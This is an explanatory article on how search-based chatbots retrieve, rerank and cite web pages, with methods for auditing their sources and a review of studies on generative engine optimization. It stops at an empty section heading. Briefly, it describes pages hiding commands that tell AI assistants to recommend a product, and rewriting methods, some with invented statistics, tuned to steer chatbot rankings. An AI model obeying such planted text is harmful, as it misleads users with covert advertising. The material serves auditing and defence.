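# How the structure of web content influences chatbots that search the web, and how far to rely on the sources they retrieve

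## How a chatbot turns web pages into an answer

A search-based chatbot is a language model that retrieves web pages and writes its answer from them, usually with citations. ChatGPT works this way when it searches the web, as do Perplexity, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews that Google places above its ordinary search results. Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An ordinary search engine lets people choose sources from a list of links, but a search-based chatbot makes that choice out of their sight and returns one finished text. Anyone who publishes a page can affect that text, whether a laboratory that tests products, a shop that sells them or a stranger on a forum. How far to rely on the answer depends on which pages the system used and what it did with them.

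To answer a question such as "Which budget air purifier is best for a bedroom?", the system decides whether to search, rewrites the question into search queries, retrieves pages, reranks them, reads some of the text, writes an answer, and attaches citations. These steps don't always happen in this order. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined recorded ChatGPT sessions and found that in some of them ChatGPT searched again after receiving the first results.

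### From the question to the search queries

Gemini first analyses the prompt and determines whether a search could improve the answer, according to Google's developer documentation. Google warns developers that Gemini may not search even when they supply the search tool. ChatGPT may also search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can turn on search themselves, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. A chatbot might or might not search to answer the purifier question. Prices and purifier models change, which favours a search, but the chatbot's training data included many purifier reviews, so it can produce a fluent answer without one.

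If the system does search, it usually writes several queries of its own instead of sending the user's words. Google, in a guide for website owners, calls this batch of queries a "query fan-out". In its example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the system might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. The purifier question might become "best budget air purifier bedroom", "quiet air purifier small room" and "air purifier under $100 test". Each query brings in its own pages, some of which cover topics the user didn't ask about.

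A chatbot can also use personal details when it rewrites a query, so two people who type the same words can get answers built from different pages. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT may draw on saved memories and approximate location, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks about nearby restaurants may trigger a search for vegan ones. Similarly, if someone who once mentioned a cat asks about purifiers, the rewritten query might include pet hair.

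### Finding pages by words and by meaning

The chatbot sends its queries to a search index, a stored copy of web text arranged for quick lookup. The search cannot return a page that isn't in the index, however good it is.

The older way to score a page against a query counts shared words. Its best-known formula is BM25, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a textbook chapter, write as a sum over the words of the query. Each word contributes

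log(N / df) × tf / (k × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg) + tf)

Here N is the number of pages in the index, df the number of pages that contain the word, tf the number of times the word occurs on the page, L the page's length and Lavg the average page length. The constants k and b set how much repetition and length matter; common values are 1.2 and 0.75. Suppose an index holds a million pages, of which 1,000 contain "purifier" and 500,000 contain "best". With base-10 logarithms, one "purifier" on a page of average length adds 1.36 to the score, while one "best" adds 0.14, because rarer words count for more. Ten mentions of "purifier" add 2.68, less than twice as much as one, so further repetition soon adds little.

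BM25 fails when the searcher and the writer choose different words. For the query "best budget air purifier bedroom", the heading "Low-cost machines that clean dust from small rooms" adds nothing to a page's score because it shares no words with the query. The heading "Best budget air fares" shares three words with the query, though it is about an unrelated topic.

The newer way compares meanings. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then computes the cosine similarity of two lists: it multiplies them position by position, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists (the length is the square root of the sum of the squares). A result of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. With three invented numbers for each text:

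| Text | Air cleaning | Low price | Small rooms | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: best budget air purifier bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Low-cost machines that clean dust from small rooms | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Best budget air fares | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |

For the second row, the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and both lists have length 3, which gives 8 / 9, or 0.89. For the third, the sum is 2 and the lengths are 3 and 2, which gives 2 / 6, or 0.33. The page that word counting missed now comes first. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, and their positions have no such readable labels. The measure compares only subject matter, so an advertisement for a bedroom purifier can score as high as a laboratory test of the same machine.

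A system can compute the embeddings of all its pages in advance and quickly compare them with a new query. A model that reads the query and a page together judges the match better, but it is slower because it would have to process every page again for each query. Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual solution, in which a fast method such as BM25 picks the leading candidates and the slower model scores only those. This second scoring is called reranking. Commercial systems also use signals that outsiders cannot see. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found that ChatGPT's ordering of sources followed similarity in meaning more than shared words, though neither explained much of that order.

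### From pages to one stream of text

Retrieval systems usually split pages into passages before comparing them with the query. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of passages of about 100 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. One reason for splitting is length, since BERT, a model many systems have used for embeddings, accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. Splitting also allows closer matches. A single embedding of a review of ten purifiers mixes all ten together, whereas a passage about one quiet bedroom model can fit the query closely. Short passages from twenty pages also take up far less of the model's input than the whole pages would.

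The model may receive a passage without the context it had on the page. For example, it can receive a sentence that ranks a purifier first but not the note, three screens further up, that the manufacturer supplied the purifier for free. An auditor who opens the page sees that note and may wrongly assume that the model had it too.

The system then builds the prompt, which is the model's input. In the simple version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the prompt contains the retrieved passages, then an instruction to answer based on them, then the user's question. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the whole prompt, including the retrieved passages, and on the answer so far.

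That calculation treats all text as words in a sequence, whether it is a measurement of how fast a purifier clears smoke, a slogan about restful nights, or a line telling AI assistants to recommend that purifier above all others. A person reading the original page would notice the advertising frame, the byline or the grey box marked "sponsored", but much of that disappears when software reduces the page to text. Developers can put labels around each passage and train the model to disregard commands inside them. This helps, but the labels are part of the same sequence as the commands, so how reliably the model keeps them separate depends on its training.

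Citations come last, and in Google's system each one links part of the answer to a web address. Google's sample output, on who won football's Euro 2024, links characters 0 to 56 to an Al Jazeera page and the next sentence to a UEFA page. A link doesn't establish that the page supports the sentence. OpenAI advises users to open the source and check, because citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong.

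### What the model knows before it searches

The model also has prior knowledge, which it learned in training. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of where the Louvre is. A model can answer that without searching because training encoded the fact in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that make up the model. This knowledge stops at the date of training. It can also be wrong, and the model often states its errors with complete confidence. Retrieved text can be newer than the model, and the user can open it.

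A chatbot's answer can mix what the model has just retrieved with what it learned in training. A sentence praising a certain purifier may come from a page retrieved a second ago or from old reviews in the training data, and the wording doesn't show which. Chen and Koudas sent 651 questions about American home internet service to the model behind their ChatGPT data, with web search on, and all 22,315 citations in the answers pointed to pages that the model's own search had returned. But in the ChatGPT answers they had collected daily over 90 days, when an answer mentioned a brand that the question had not named, 46% of the time no cited page named that brand either.

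That figure probably overstates the role of memory, since some of the names could have come from pages that the system retrieved but did not cite. A comparison of brands with equal support from cited pages gives stronger evidence. Those that the model also recommended without searching had 5.8 times the odds of appearing in the answer. The tests used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and larger models may rely on memory more or less. Still, the links under an answer can account for only part of its content.

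### The chance that a page earns a citation

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, breaks the chance that a chatbot cites a given page into three factors:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search used) × Pr(retrieved, given search) × Pr(cited, given retrieved)

The equation holds exactly as long as the chatbot cites only pages that its search returned. Suppose that a small testing site publishes a page on bedroom purifiers and that, in invented figures, the factors are 0.8, 0.25 and 0.4. Then

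0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.08

Of every 100 answers a chatbot gives to the question, 80 use a web search, 20 of those searches return the page, and 8 of the answers cite it. A consultant could report this as 40% of the answers whose search found the page, 10% of the answers that used search, or 8% of all answers. Martinez warns against leaving out the answers that involved no search, because readers then mistake the higher percentage for the page's overall visibility.

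Raising one factor can also lower another. If the site rewrites its page so that the last factor rises to 0.5, but the new wording matches the queries less well and the middle factor drops to 0.15, the product falls to 0.06. The rewrite would still look successful in a test that gives both versions of the page directly to the model. The last factor covers reranking and reading as well as the choice of citations. The equation doesn't account for influence without a link, as when an answer uses a page's argument but cites another source.

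All three factors matter to publishers. If the chatbot doesn't search, its answer relies on brands in the model's training data, which helps established manufacturers and shuts out new ones. Publishers can do little to prompt a search beyond releasing recent prices and product models for people to ask about. When the chatbot does search, retrieval determines which pages it can use, so publishers open their sites to the chatbots' crawlers (the programs that collect pages) and write titles to match the queries they expect. A citation brings visitors, and a recommendation can bring a sale even if nobody clicks. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of changing or placing web content so that chatbots cite it or repeat it more often. The name comes from a paper that Aggarwal and colleagues first released in November 2023.

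Honest and dishonest GEO both work through the text that the model takes in, so Martinez distinguishes them by what the publisher did to that text: whether the rewriting preserved the facts, whether the statistics and reviews are genuine, whether the page hides commands to the model, and whether the commercial interest is disclosed. In the guide for website owners that it announced in May, Google (2026) dismisses many popular GEO tricks as ineffective, at least for its own search.

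Commercial text can reach an answer without any tricks. HouseFresh's *Beware of the Google AI salesman and its cronies*, an article from mid-2025, traced the facts that AI Overviews cited about air purifiers and found that 43.1% came from manufacturers: 19.4% through links to their own websites and 23.7% through shop listings built from their data. HouseFresh reviews air purifiers and competes with those pages for readers, so it has a stake in the result. But its count fits how retrieval works, since a product page is naturally close in meaning to a question about the product.

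### The order of checks

An auditor does best to run the checks in the order of the pipeline, because an early finding can make a later test pointless. For example, if the search never returned a page, the page's layout cannot be why the chatbot cited it. Someone with only a single answer and no access to the system's records can go straight to the fifth check.

1. Establish whether the chatbot searched, which queries it sent, which pages came back and which of them the model read.
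2. Test whether layout or wording made a difference, by changing one feature of a page at a time. For a question like the purifier one, look separately at comparison pages and ranked lists, which arrive with a recommendation already made.
3. Find out how the model weighed pages that contradict one another or contradict its prior knowledge.
4. Measure how far an outsider could move the answer by publishing or editing a page.
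5. Open the cited pages. Check that they support the sentences they stand behind, and that five sources are not five copies of one press release.
6. Choose defences against the weaknesses that turned up, and decide for which questions the answer is good enough to act on.

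## Tracing which pages the chatbot searched for and read

In the earlier example, a chatbot cites the testing site's purifier page in 8 of every 100 answers. A consultant who asks the question 20 times has an 81% chance of getting at least one answer that cites the page, and can put a screenshot of it into a sales pitch. A sceptic has a 92% chance of getting an answer without the citation on the first try, and can save a screenshot of that. Both screenshots are genuine, but neither shows how often the page appears, whether the chatbot searched, or which other pages it found. To learn this, an auditor has to ask the question many times and record every run (one complete answer from a new conversation).

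### How much the sources change from run to run

Researchers usually compare the sources of two runs by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources the runs share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. If two answers cite ten pages each and share five, they cite 15 distinct pages in total, so the similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode 32 German questions about Swiss consumer topics between January and March. The similarity of the cited sources from one day to the next averaged between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the topic. Two lists of equal length with a similarity of 0.35 share about half their sources, although the paper describes this as a turnover of 65%. When the researchers repeated each question up to ten times within 24 hours, they found similarities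 of 0.32 to 0.43. Since sources differed about as much between runs on the same day as between runs on different days, new or edited web pages can explain little of the change. Brand names changed somewhat less than sources, with day-to-day similarities of 0.45 to 0.59.

The answer can change along with the sources. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) asked five search-based systems yes-or-no questions and repeated them five minutes later. Between 9% and 27% of the answers changed, depending on the system, even though the researchers had set the models' randomness to zero wherever they could. For example, an AI Overview first said that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then said five minutes later that it does.

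### How many runs are enough

If a chatbot cites a page in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing that page at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A page with a citation rate of 20% has a 0.8^8 = 0.17 chance of being absent from all of eight runs, so the chance of seeing it at least once is about 83%.

| Share of runs that cite the page | Seen in 1 run | Seen at least once in 8 runs | Seen at least once in 20 runs |
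|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Measuring how often a chatbot cites a page takes far more runs than finding out that it cites the page at all. The standard error of a measured share is the square root of p × (1 − p) / n, which for a rate of 20% is 14 percentage points with eight runs and 5 points with 64. Eight runs without a citation don't prove much either, because a page with a citation rate of 31% would still be absent from all eight about one time in 20.

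Based on resampling of their own ten-run data, Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per question per day for tracking brands and eight for tracking sources. Martinez accepts these numbers only as a starting point, since the data come from a small set of Swiss questions, and advises auditors to continue until the margin of error is small enough for their decision. The formulas also assume that runs are independent and that p stays the same. Twenty runs within one hour all depend on the state of the search index in that hour, so spreading them over several days is better.

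Comparisons between websites need even more data. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) gives an example from 200 questions about running gear, in which Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of ChatGPT's citations and Runner's World about 6%. The 95% intervals overlapped, at 5.5% to 12.5% for Tom's Guide and 4% to 8% for Runner's World, so the sample was too small to establish which site ChatGPT cites more.

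### What to record

For each run, the auditor should write down:

- the exact question, the date and time, the location and the device;
- the product, the model and the mode (such as a fast or a "thinking" mode), and whether the user was logged in and had memory switched on;
- whether the chatbot searched, and with which queries;
- the pages that the search returned, in order;
- the pages that the answer cited, with their final addresses after any redirects, and a saved copy of each.

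Some of these details change the result even though they look trivial. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, made tiny edits to 200 queries, such as writing "what's" for "what is" or dropping a question mark. They compared the results using rank-biased overlap, which resembles Jaccard similarity but gives more weight to the top of a list. For AI Overviews, the overlap was 0.69 when the same query was run twice, but 0.49 between the original query and the edited one. For Google's ordinary results it fell from 0.86 to 0.74, and for Gemini it hardly changed. Switching between a phone and a desktop computer also changed the AI Overview's sources noticeably, but switching between a city in Texas and one in New Jersey made little difference. Martinez recommends testing three to five phrasings of each question. An auditor should report the results for each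 phrasing as well as the average, in case the page appears under only one of them.

An audit should also count answers the chatbot gives without searching. Kirsten and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search. When asked about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, it didn't search, lacked the recent news, and answered that he was alive. An audit that kept only answers with sources would have excluded this answer, even though a user could have received it.

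A lack of citations is an imperfect sign that a chatbot did not search. In the repeated runs by Schulte and colleagues, 57.8% of ChatGPT's answers had no citations, which they attribute to ChatGPT not searching. That is a fair guess for ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas re-sent questions that ChatGPT had already answered. The earlier answers had lacked citations in 83% of the cases where ChatGPT did not search when asked again, and in 7% of the cases where it did. The guess fails for other systems. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that older models gave in spring 2025. Gemini had answered without fetching a page 34% of the time, but 92% of its answers had no clickable citation, so many of them drew on a search and gave the user no way to check it.

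### Why a result for one chatbot says little about another

Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and Gemini on several thousand queries for which all three gave sources. Although Google runs all three, the average similarity between their sources was only 0.18 for AI Overviews and ordinary search, 0.16 for Gemini and ordinary search, and 0.11 for the two AI products. Randomness alone cannot explain this, because similarity between repeated runs of the same product reached 0.46 for Gemini and 0.66 for AI Overviews. Products from different companies differ at least as much. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, submitted 117 real shopping questions and found that ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average 5.4% of the websites they displayed, and none in three quarters of the comparisons.

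Low overlap doesn't prove that the sources are bad, because different pages can support the same facts. Grossman and colleagues also compared the ordinary results of Google and Bing, and found that they overlapped even less than Google's ordinary results did with either of Google's AI products. Kirsten and colleagues found that AI systems covered about as many aspects of a topic as Google's first page, though 53% of the websites behind AI Overviews were missing from Google's top ten and 27% from its top 100. But an auditor who tests one chatbot, or looks at Google's results, cannot assume that another chatbot read the same pages.

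### Three ways to observe retrieval

An auditor can collect finished answers from the consumer product, as any user could. An auditor can also replay the questions through the company's API (application programming interface), which developers' programs use to reach the model, or record the trace, the stream of data the company's servers send to the browser while the chatbot answers.

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses |
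|---|---|---|
| Finished answers | The text and links that users get | The search queries, the pages found but not cited, and sometimes the model's name |
| API replay | The queries and, for ChatGPT, the full list of returned pages | The consumer product's own instructions, memory and settings |
| Traces from the web product | Queries, returned pages, extracts and citations for the answer the user sees | Whatever the company leaves out of the stream |

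How much a replay reveals depends on the company. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that OpenAI's API lists both the pages the search returned and those the answer cites, while Gemini's lists only the sources used in the answer. If a page is missing from Gemini's list, an auditor can't tell whether the search didn't return it or the model didn't use it.

A company may also shorten the list of pages before releasing it. In the 2025 data, Strauss and colleagues found that the pages in GPT-4o's search log matched its citations almost exactly, though 7% of its citations pointed to pages absent from the log. They suspected that OpenAI was removing most uncited pages. OpenAI's API now returns much longer lists, but outsiders still can't confirm that these are complete. Even when a page is listed, the model may have read only a passage from it.

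### What a replay of ChatGPT's searches found

Chen and Koudas used both finished answers and a replay, obtaining each through the APIs. From 24 June to 21 September 2026 they sent the same questions every day to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and gathered 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. They chose two contrasting markets, with 651 questions about American home internet, which a few large brands dominate, and 55 about proposal-writing software for architects, engineers and builders, which many small, little-known vendors sell.

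The daily answers didn't include the search results, so the researchers sent the questions again, 13 times by 7 October, and recorded every search. In the last two weeks of the daily collection, ChatGPT had cited 59% of the pages that it cited in this replay. The comparable overlap within the daily collection was 65%, so the replay was a reasonable substitute for the original answers.

For home internet, ChatGPT's search returned an average of 26 pages per question and the answer cited 3, always from the pages returned. ChatGPT cited pages near the top of the list far more often, including 43.8% of those in first place, 12.2% of those in places 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. Part of the advantage of being listed first comes from the order itself, since the model also favoured whichever source came first when Chen and Koudas rotated the list. In the software market, ChatGPT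 cited 57.1% of the pages in first place and 8.3% of those in places 11 to 20.

ChatGPT wrote about four queries for each search and changed them every time. It added the current year to 23% of the queries and a brand that the user hadn't mentioned to 28%. Two runs of a question on the same day shared 2.7% of their queries and 15% of their cited pages. The changing queries help explain why sources vary so much even when the question and the web stay the same.

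Chen and Koudas then examined why some pages of a website are cited more often than others. They compared pages only within the same website so that a famous site's reputation could not distort the result. How often the replay returned a page, and how often it placed the page in the top five, explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations. Page features such as length, headings and match with users' questions explained 2.8%. When they shuffled the retrieval figures among the pages of each site, the 32% fell to almost zero, so the link is unlikely to be an accident of the method.

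Part of the gap between 32% and 2.8% arises because ChatGPT can cite a page only if it appears in the search results, so retrieval was bound to predict citation better than anything earlier in the process. The 32% also includes some of the effect of a page's wording, because wording helps determine which pages the search returns. For the software vendors, the figures were 30% and 10%, and with only 629 pages, chance could account for the difference. Even so, an auditor who wants to know why one page of a site gets cited and another does not should look at the search results before comparing headings.

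Searching Google won't reproduce the list of pages a chatbot retrieved. For home internet, 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results and 99% from Bing's top 30, even when Chen and Koudas entered the queries that ChatGPT had written. For about half of the pages, Google's top 50 included the same website, but usually a different page from it. Gemini uses Google Search, yet 93% of the pages it cited were missing from Google's top 50.

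The results also go out of date. Chen and Koudas divided the 90 days into two-week windows and measured how much of the variation between pages of the same site any two windows shared. Within a single window, about two thirds of the variation was repeatable. Two weeks later, 40% remained for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. Ten weeks later, the figures were 14%, 29% and zero. For the same reason, the October replay explained 42% of ChatGPT's citations from the last days of the collection but only 14% of those from the first two weeks. A replay today can therefore reveal little about the sources of an answer from last spring.

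The Gemini model in these tests (3.1 Flash Lite) is small, like GPT-5.4 nano, and a stronger model may search quite differently. Chen and Koudas wrote the questions, which were commercial and in English, for companies that use their monitoring platform.

### What the traces from ChatGPT's website add

Jiang and colleagues recorded traces from the web version of ChatGPT between March and July 2026. They took 80 questions from real conversations, half in English and half in Chinese, and ran each one 20 times with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. They covered only about 30 questions with GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking before OpenAI retired those settings, so the rows below are not strictly comparable.

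| ChatGPT setting | Search queries per run | Main pages returned | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 19 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 74 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23 | 6.5 |

The "cited" column uses a broad definition. Jiang and colleagues count a page as cited if ChatGPT attached it to a source that it displayed, even when the user saw no separate link.

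The Thinking setting searched again in 71% of its runs, and more than half of its later queries restricted the search to a particular website. The Instant settings rarely searched twice. For questions in Chinese, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant used only English queries in about two thirds of the runs. Searching only in English could exclude a Chinese publisher's pages before ChatGPT compared any Chinese pages with the question.

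The traces also show which pages ChatGPT finds regularly and which it finds by chance. Over 20 runs, GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved an average of 132 different pages per question. Of these, 44.5% appeared in only one run and 7.7% in at least 14. Pages that appeared more often were also more likely to be cited, though the association was modest. An auditor who has time to read only ten pages should choose those that appear regularly, since a page from a single run may never appear again.

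Traces give a closer record of what the model read than the other methods do, because they include the extract returned with each page. In GPT-5.5 Instant, 17% of the extracts from cited pages were at least 500 characters long, compared with 2% of those from uncited pages. Longer extracts may give the model more information to use, or they may come from certain kinds of site. Traces can also be incomplete, and for GPT-5.3 the search queries were missing from 261 of the 1,600 runs. Twice, ChatGPT switched to another model without notice, after 14 and 16 successful runs, so an auditor who had recorded the model only at the start would have mixed two models in one result. Asking the chatbot which model it is isn't a reliable check, since Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had no way to verify the answer they got from the logged-out version of ChatGPT.

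### How far a replay can stand in for the web product

Jiang and colleagues also ran each question 20 times through OpenAI's API and collected five pages of Google results for it. Together, the API and Google returned 28.3% of the pages that GPT-5.3 Instant cited in ChatGPT on the web, and 26.2% of those that GPT-5.5 Instant cited. This test is strict because a page that ChatGPT cited once in 20 runs counts as much as a page it cited every time. When matching websites instead of exact pages, the share rose to about half.

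Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a similar gap when they sent each shopping question to the consumer product and then, a fraction of a second after capturing the answer, to the API. On average, the two had 12.0% of their displayed websites in common for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Ordinary variation between runs accounts for some of the difference, but the consumer product and the API also differ in ways that an auditor can't remove. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health questions, points to the instructions and saved memories built into consumer chatbots, some of which the companies do not publish.

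An API replay is therefore better for learning how a system searches and which websites it tends to find than for reconstructing a particular user's answer. If the replay never returns a page that a user remembers seeing, that is only weak evidence that the chatbot didn't cite it.

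## Testing whether layout and wording change what is cited

Once an auditor knows which pages a search returned, they can investigate why the chatbot cited some but not others. Consultants who sell GEO often credit the form of the page. They tell publishers to add headings, summary boxes, frequently asked questions (FAQs) and markup, which is code that labels text for software as, for example, a price, a date or an author's name. If such additions determined which pages were cited, a citation would be poor evidence that a page was more accurate or relevant than its competitors.

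Researchers have tested this in three ways, and much of their disagreement comes from the choice of test.

| Test | What the researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sources | Give the model a set of pages, rewrite one of them and compare the answers | Whether the rewrite changes how the model uses a page it already has | Whether a search would still find the page |
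| Whole pipeline | Rewrite a page, put it back into a search index and run every step again | At which step the page gains or loses | Whether a commercial system would behave the same way |
| Live pages | Count the citations of real pages with and without a feature | Which features go together with citations in real products | Whether the feature caused the citations |

Most studies use a fixed set of sources. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes this as the standard way to compare rewriting methods, because it separates the effect of wording from the changes in search results described in the previous section.

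### What "up to 40%" measured

The figure consultants quote most often comes from the paper that gave GEO its name. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) collected 10,000 queries and kept 1,000 for the final test. For each query, they gave the text of the top five Google results to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which wrote five answers. They then picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine ways, for example by adding quotations or statistics, smoothing the prose, or repeating keywords from the query.

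Their main measure was each page's share of the answer, with more weight on the earlier sentences. For the sentences s that cite a page, in an answer of n sentences, the score is

Σ words(s) × e^(−position(s) / n) / total words

and the scores of all five pages are then scaled to add up to 100. Suppose that an answer has five sentences of equal length and that each cites a different page. The page behind the first sentence scores 28.7, the one behind the third 19.2 and the one behind the last 12.9. If the model moved the third sentence to the front, that page's score would rise by 49%, although the answer would contain exactly the same words.

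The chosen page scored 19.3 on average without rewriting. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, a gain of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2, a gain of 31%. Smoother prose raised it to 24.7, while repeating keywords lowered it to 17.7. An earlier draft of *GEO* reported a best gain of 37%.

"Up to 40%" is therefore the increase in a page's share of the answer when the researchers had already given that page to the model. As Martinez points out, it doesn't mean that a search is 40% more likely to find the page or that 40% more people will visit it. Since the scores always add up to 100, one page can gain only what the others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to the text of all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% and the page ranked first lost 30%.

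They also ran a smaller test of 200 queries on Perplexity, where quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1. This shows that the effect was not limited to GPT-3.5. But the researchers uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them either.

The rewrites did not have to be true, whereas an honest publisher can add only statistics that exist. In one published example, the rewriting model added an unsourced claim that robot use had risen by 70% in a decade, and the page's score went up by 65.5%.

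### Later tests with fixed sources

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a wider range of material, covering six domains: shop products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. They measured how many places earlier the answer cited a page after the rewrite. With GPT-4o mini as the answering model, they tested nine methods in each domain and found a statistically significant improvement in three of the 54 combinations. With Claude 3.5 Haiku they found none.

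Two of the three successes came from putting a formatted summary at the top of the page, which moved shop products up by 0.36 places on average and video games by 0.24. The third came from a general polish of shop pages, which moved them up by 0.18 places. The summary left 61% of the shop products where they were, moved 26% up and moved 13% down. By comparison, when the researchers moved an unchanged shop page to first place in the model's input, the answer cited it 2.77 places earlier.

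The significance test could detect only improvements, so the count of three can't show how many methods did harm. Some probably did, since adding statistics, one of the most successful methods in the 2023 experiment, moved pages in the debate domain down 0.80 places.

Puerto and colleagues also let several publishers use the same method at once. The average gain per publisher shrank as more joined in and approached zero when all of them did. This is expected in a ranking, because only one page can come first. A consultant's evidence that a method worked for a client last year therefore does not show that it will still work once the client's competitors use it too.

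Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier results to the measure, since a page can fill more of an answer without appearing any earlier in it. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the 2023 data quotations raised the score by about as much with the weighting for position as without it. The two experiments also used different models, questions and competing pages, and nobody has varied these one at a time to find out which matter.

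### Two sources that differ in one respect

Rewriting a page usually changes many features at once. Adding statistics, for example, also makes the page longer, more specific and perhaps more relevant to the question. *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) tested features separately by showing models two versions of the same product review that differed in only one feature, and recording which version the model cited first. All three authors work for Sprinklr, which sells marketing software.

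The researchers started from 100 reviews and replaced the brand names with invented ones so that brand recognition could not bias the models' choices. GPT-4o then wrote 80 pairs of texts for each of 18 features. The researchers asked the models about each pair using three phrasings of the question, showed most pairs in both orders and repeated every combination five times. With six models, this came to 252,000 trials.

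They report odds ratios, which measure how many times higher the odds of an outcome are under one condition than under another. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. With two sources, an odds ratio of 4 means the model cites the favoured version first in about four trials out of five.

| Difference between the two sources | Lowest odds ratio among the six models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic of the question, or about another product | 221 | over 10,000 |
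| First in the input, or second | 1,795 | over 10,000 |
| Dated 2026, or dated 2019 | 14 | over 10,000 |
| With a price, or without | 6.3 | over 10,000 |
| With the words of the question, or without | 6.0 | 40 |
| Confident wording, or hedged | 2.7 | 754 |
| Related facts together, or scattered | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Organised sections, or dense paragraphs | 0.78 | 1.68 |

Odds ratios above 10,000 mean only that one version won nearly every time. Vishwakarma and colleagues report that topic, position, price and date each had odds ratios above 100 in all six models, but their own figures for price are between 6 and 36 in four of them. Price still had an effect in every model, though a smaller one than their summary suggests.

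Organised sections made no consistent difference. Three models slightly favoured them and three slightly favoured dense paragraphs, and even the highest ratio, 1.68, corresponds to 63 first citations out of 100. This is partly because the models almost always cite whichever text comes first when two contain the same facts, and a tidier layout rarely changes that.

Some of the features that did matter are bad guides to quality. The versions dated 2019 and 2026 had the same content, so a publisher could make a page more likely to be cited just by changing its date. The models also preferred confident claims to hedged ones with the same figures, which would put a careful tester at a disadvantage against a salesman. However, few real reviewers hedge as heavily as the experiment's examples, one of which describes a vacuum cleaner that "might possibly deliver cleaning".

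Testing two nearly identical texts against each other also makes small differences look more important than they would be among the 20 or more pages that ChatGPT usually retrieves. Those pages differ in subject, length, age and publisher.

### A test with real web pages and current chatbots

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved the experiment onto the public web. They invented 80 brands and published six pages about the same product for each. One page had a plain description and reviews, and the other five had versions rewritten by different GEO methods. The researchers gave the addresses to ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 Thinking and xAI's chatbot Grok, and asked each to open the pages and rank the products.

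The version written by a method called CORE came first for 76% of the brands in ChatGPT, 68% in Grok and 66% in Gemini, when chance alone would give 17%. None of the other four methods exceeded 12% in any of the three chatbots. CORE has a model rank the products, revises the text in response and repeats the process, instead of following a general recipe such as "add statistics". In the last rounds, the rankings came from ChatGPT itself. So wording can have a large effect on a current chatbot when someone tunes the text against that chatbot's own rankings. The tuning may not work on every model, though. When Kong and colleagues gave the same texts directly to Claude Sonnet 5.5, it ranked the CORE version last on average and put the plain original first for 45% of the brands.

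The order of the links mattered too. In ChatGPT, the CORE version won for 94% of the brands when its link came first and for 74% when it came last. In Gemini, it won for 83% when the researchers shuffled the links, but for only 29% when its link always came first and 24% when it always came last. Shuffling should give a result between 24% and 29%, so something other than position must have varied between the runs. The Gemini figures are therefore less certain than the large margin suggests.

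Kong and colleagues also checked whether the product specifications supported the numbers in the new descriptions. Their software flagged all 80 descriptions from the "add statistics" method and only 6 of the other 320. The instructions for that method had allowed invented data, and one description included an "18% improvement in heat retention" that appeared nowhere in the specifications. Three human reviewers checked a sample of 50 descriptions, and their majority verdict matched the software's every time.

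The chatbots received the addresses of live pages and did not need to search, so this is still a test with fixed sources. The rewriting also covered the customer reviews, which a seller has no right to change.

### When the search has to find the page again

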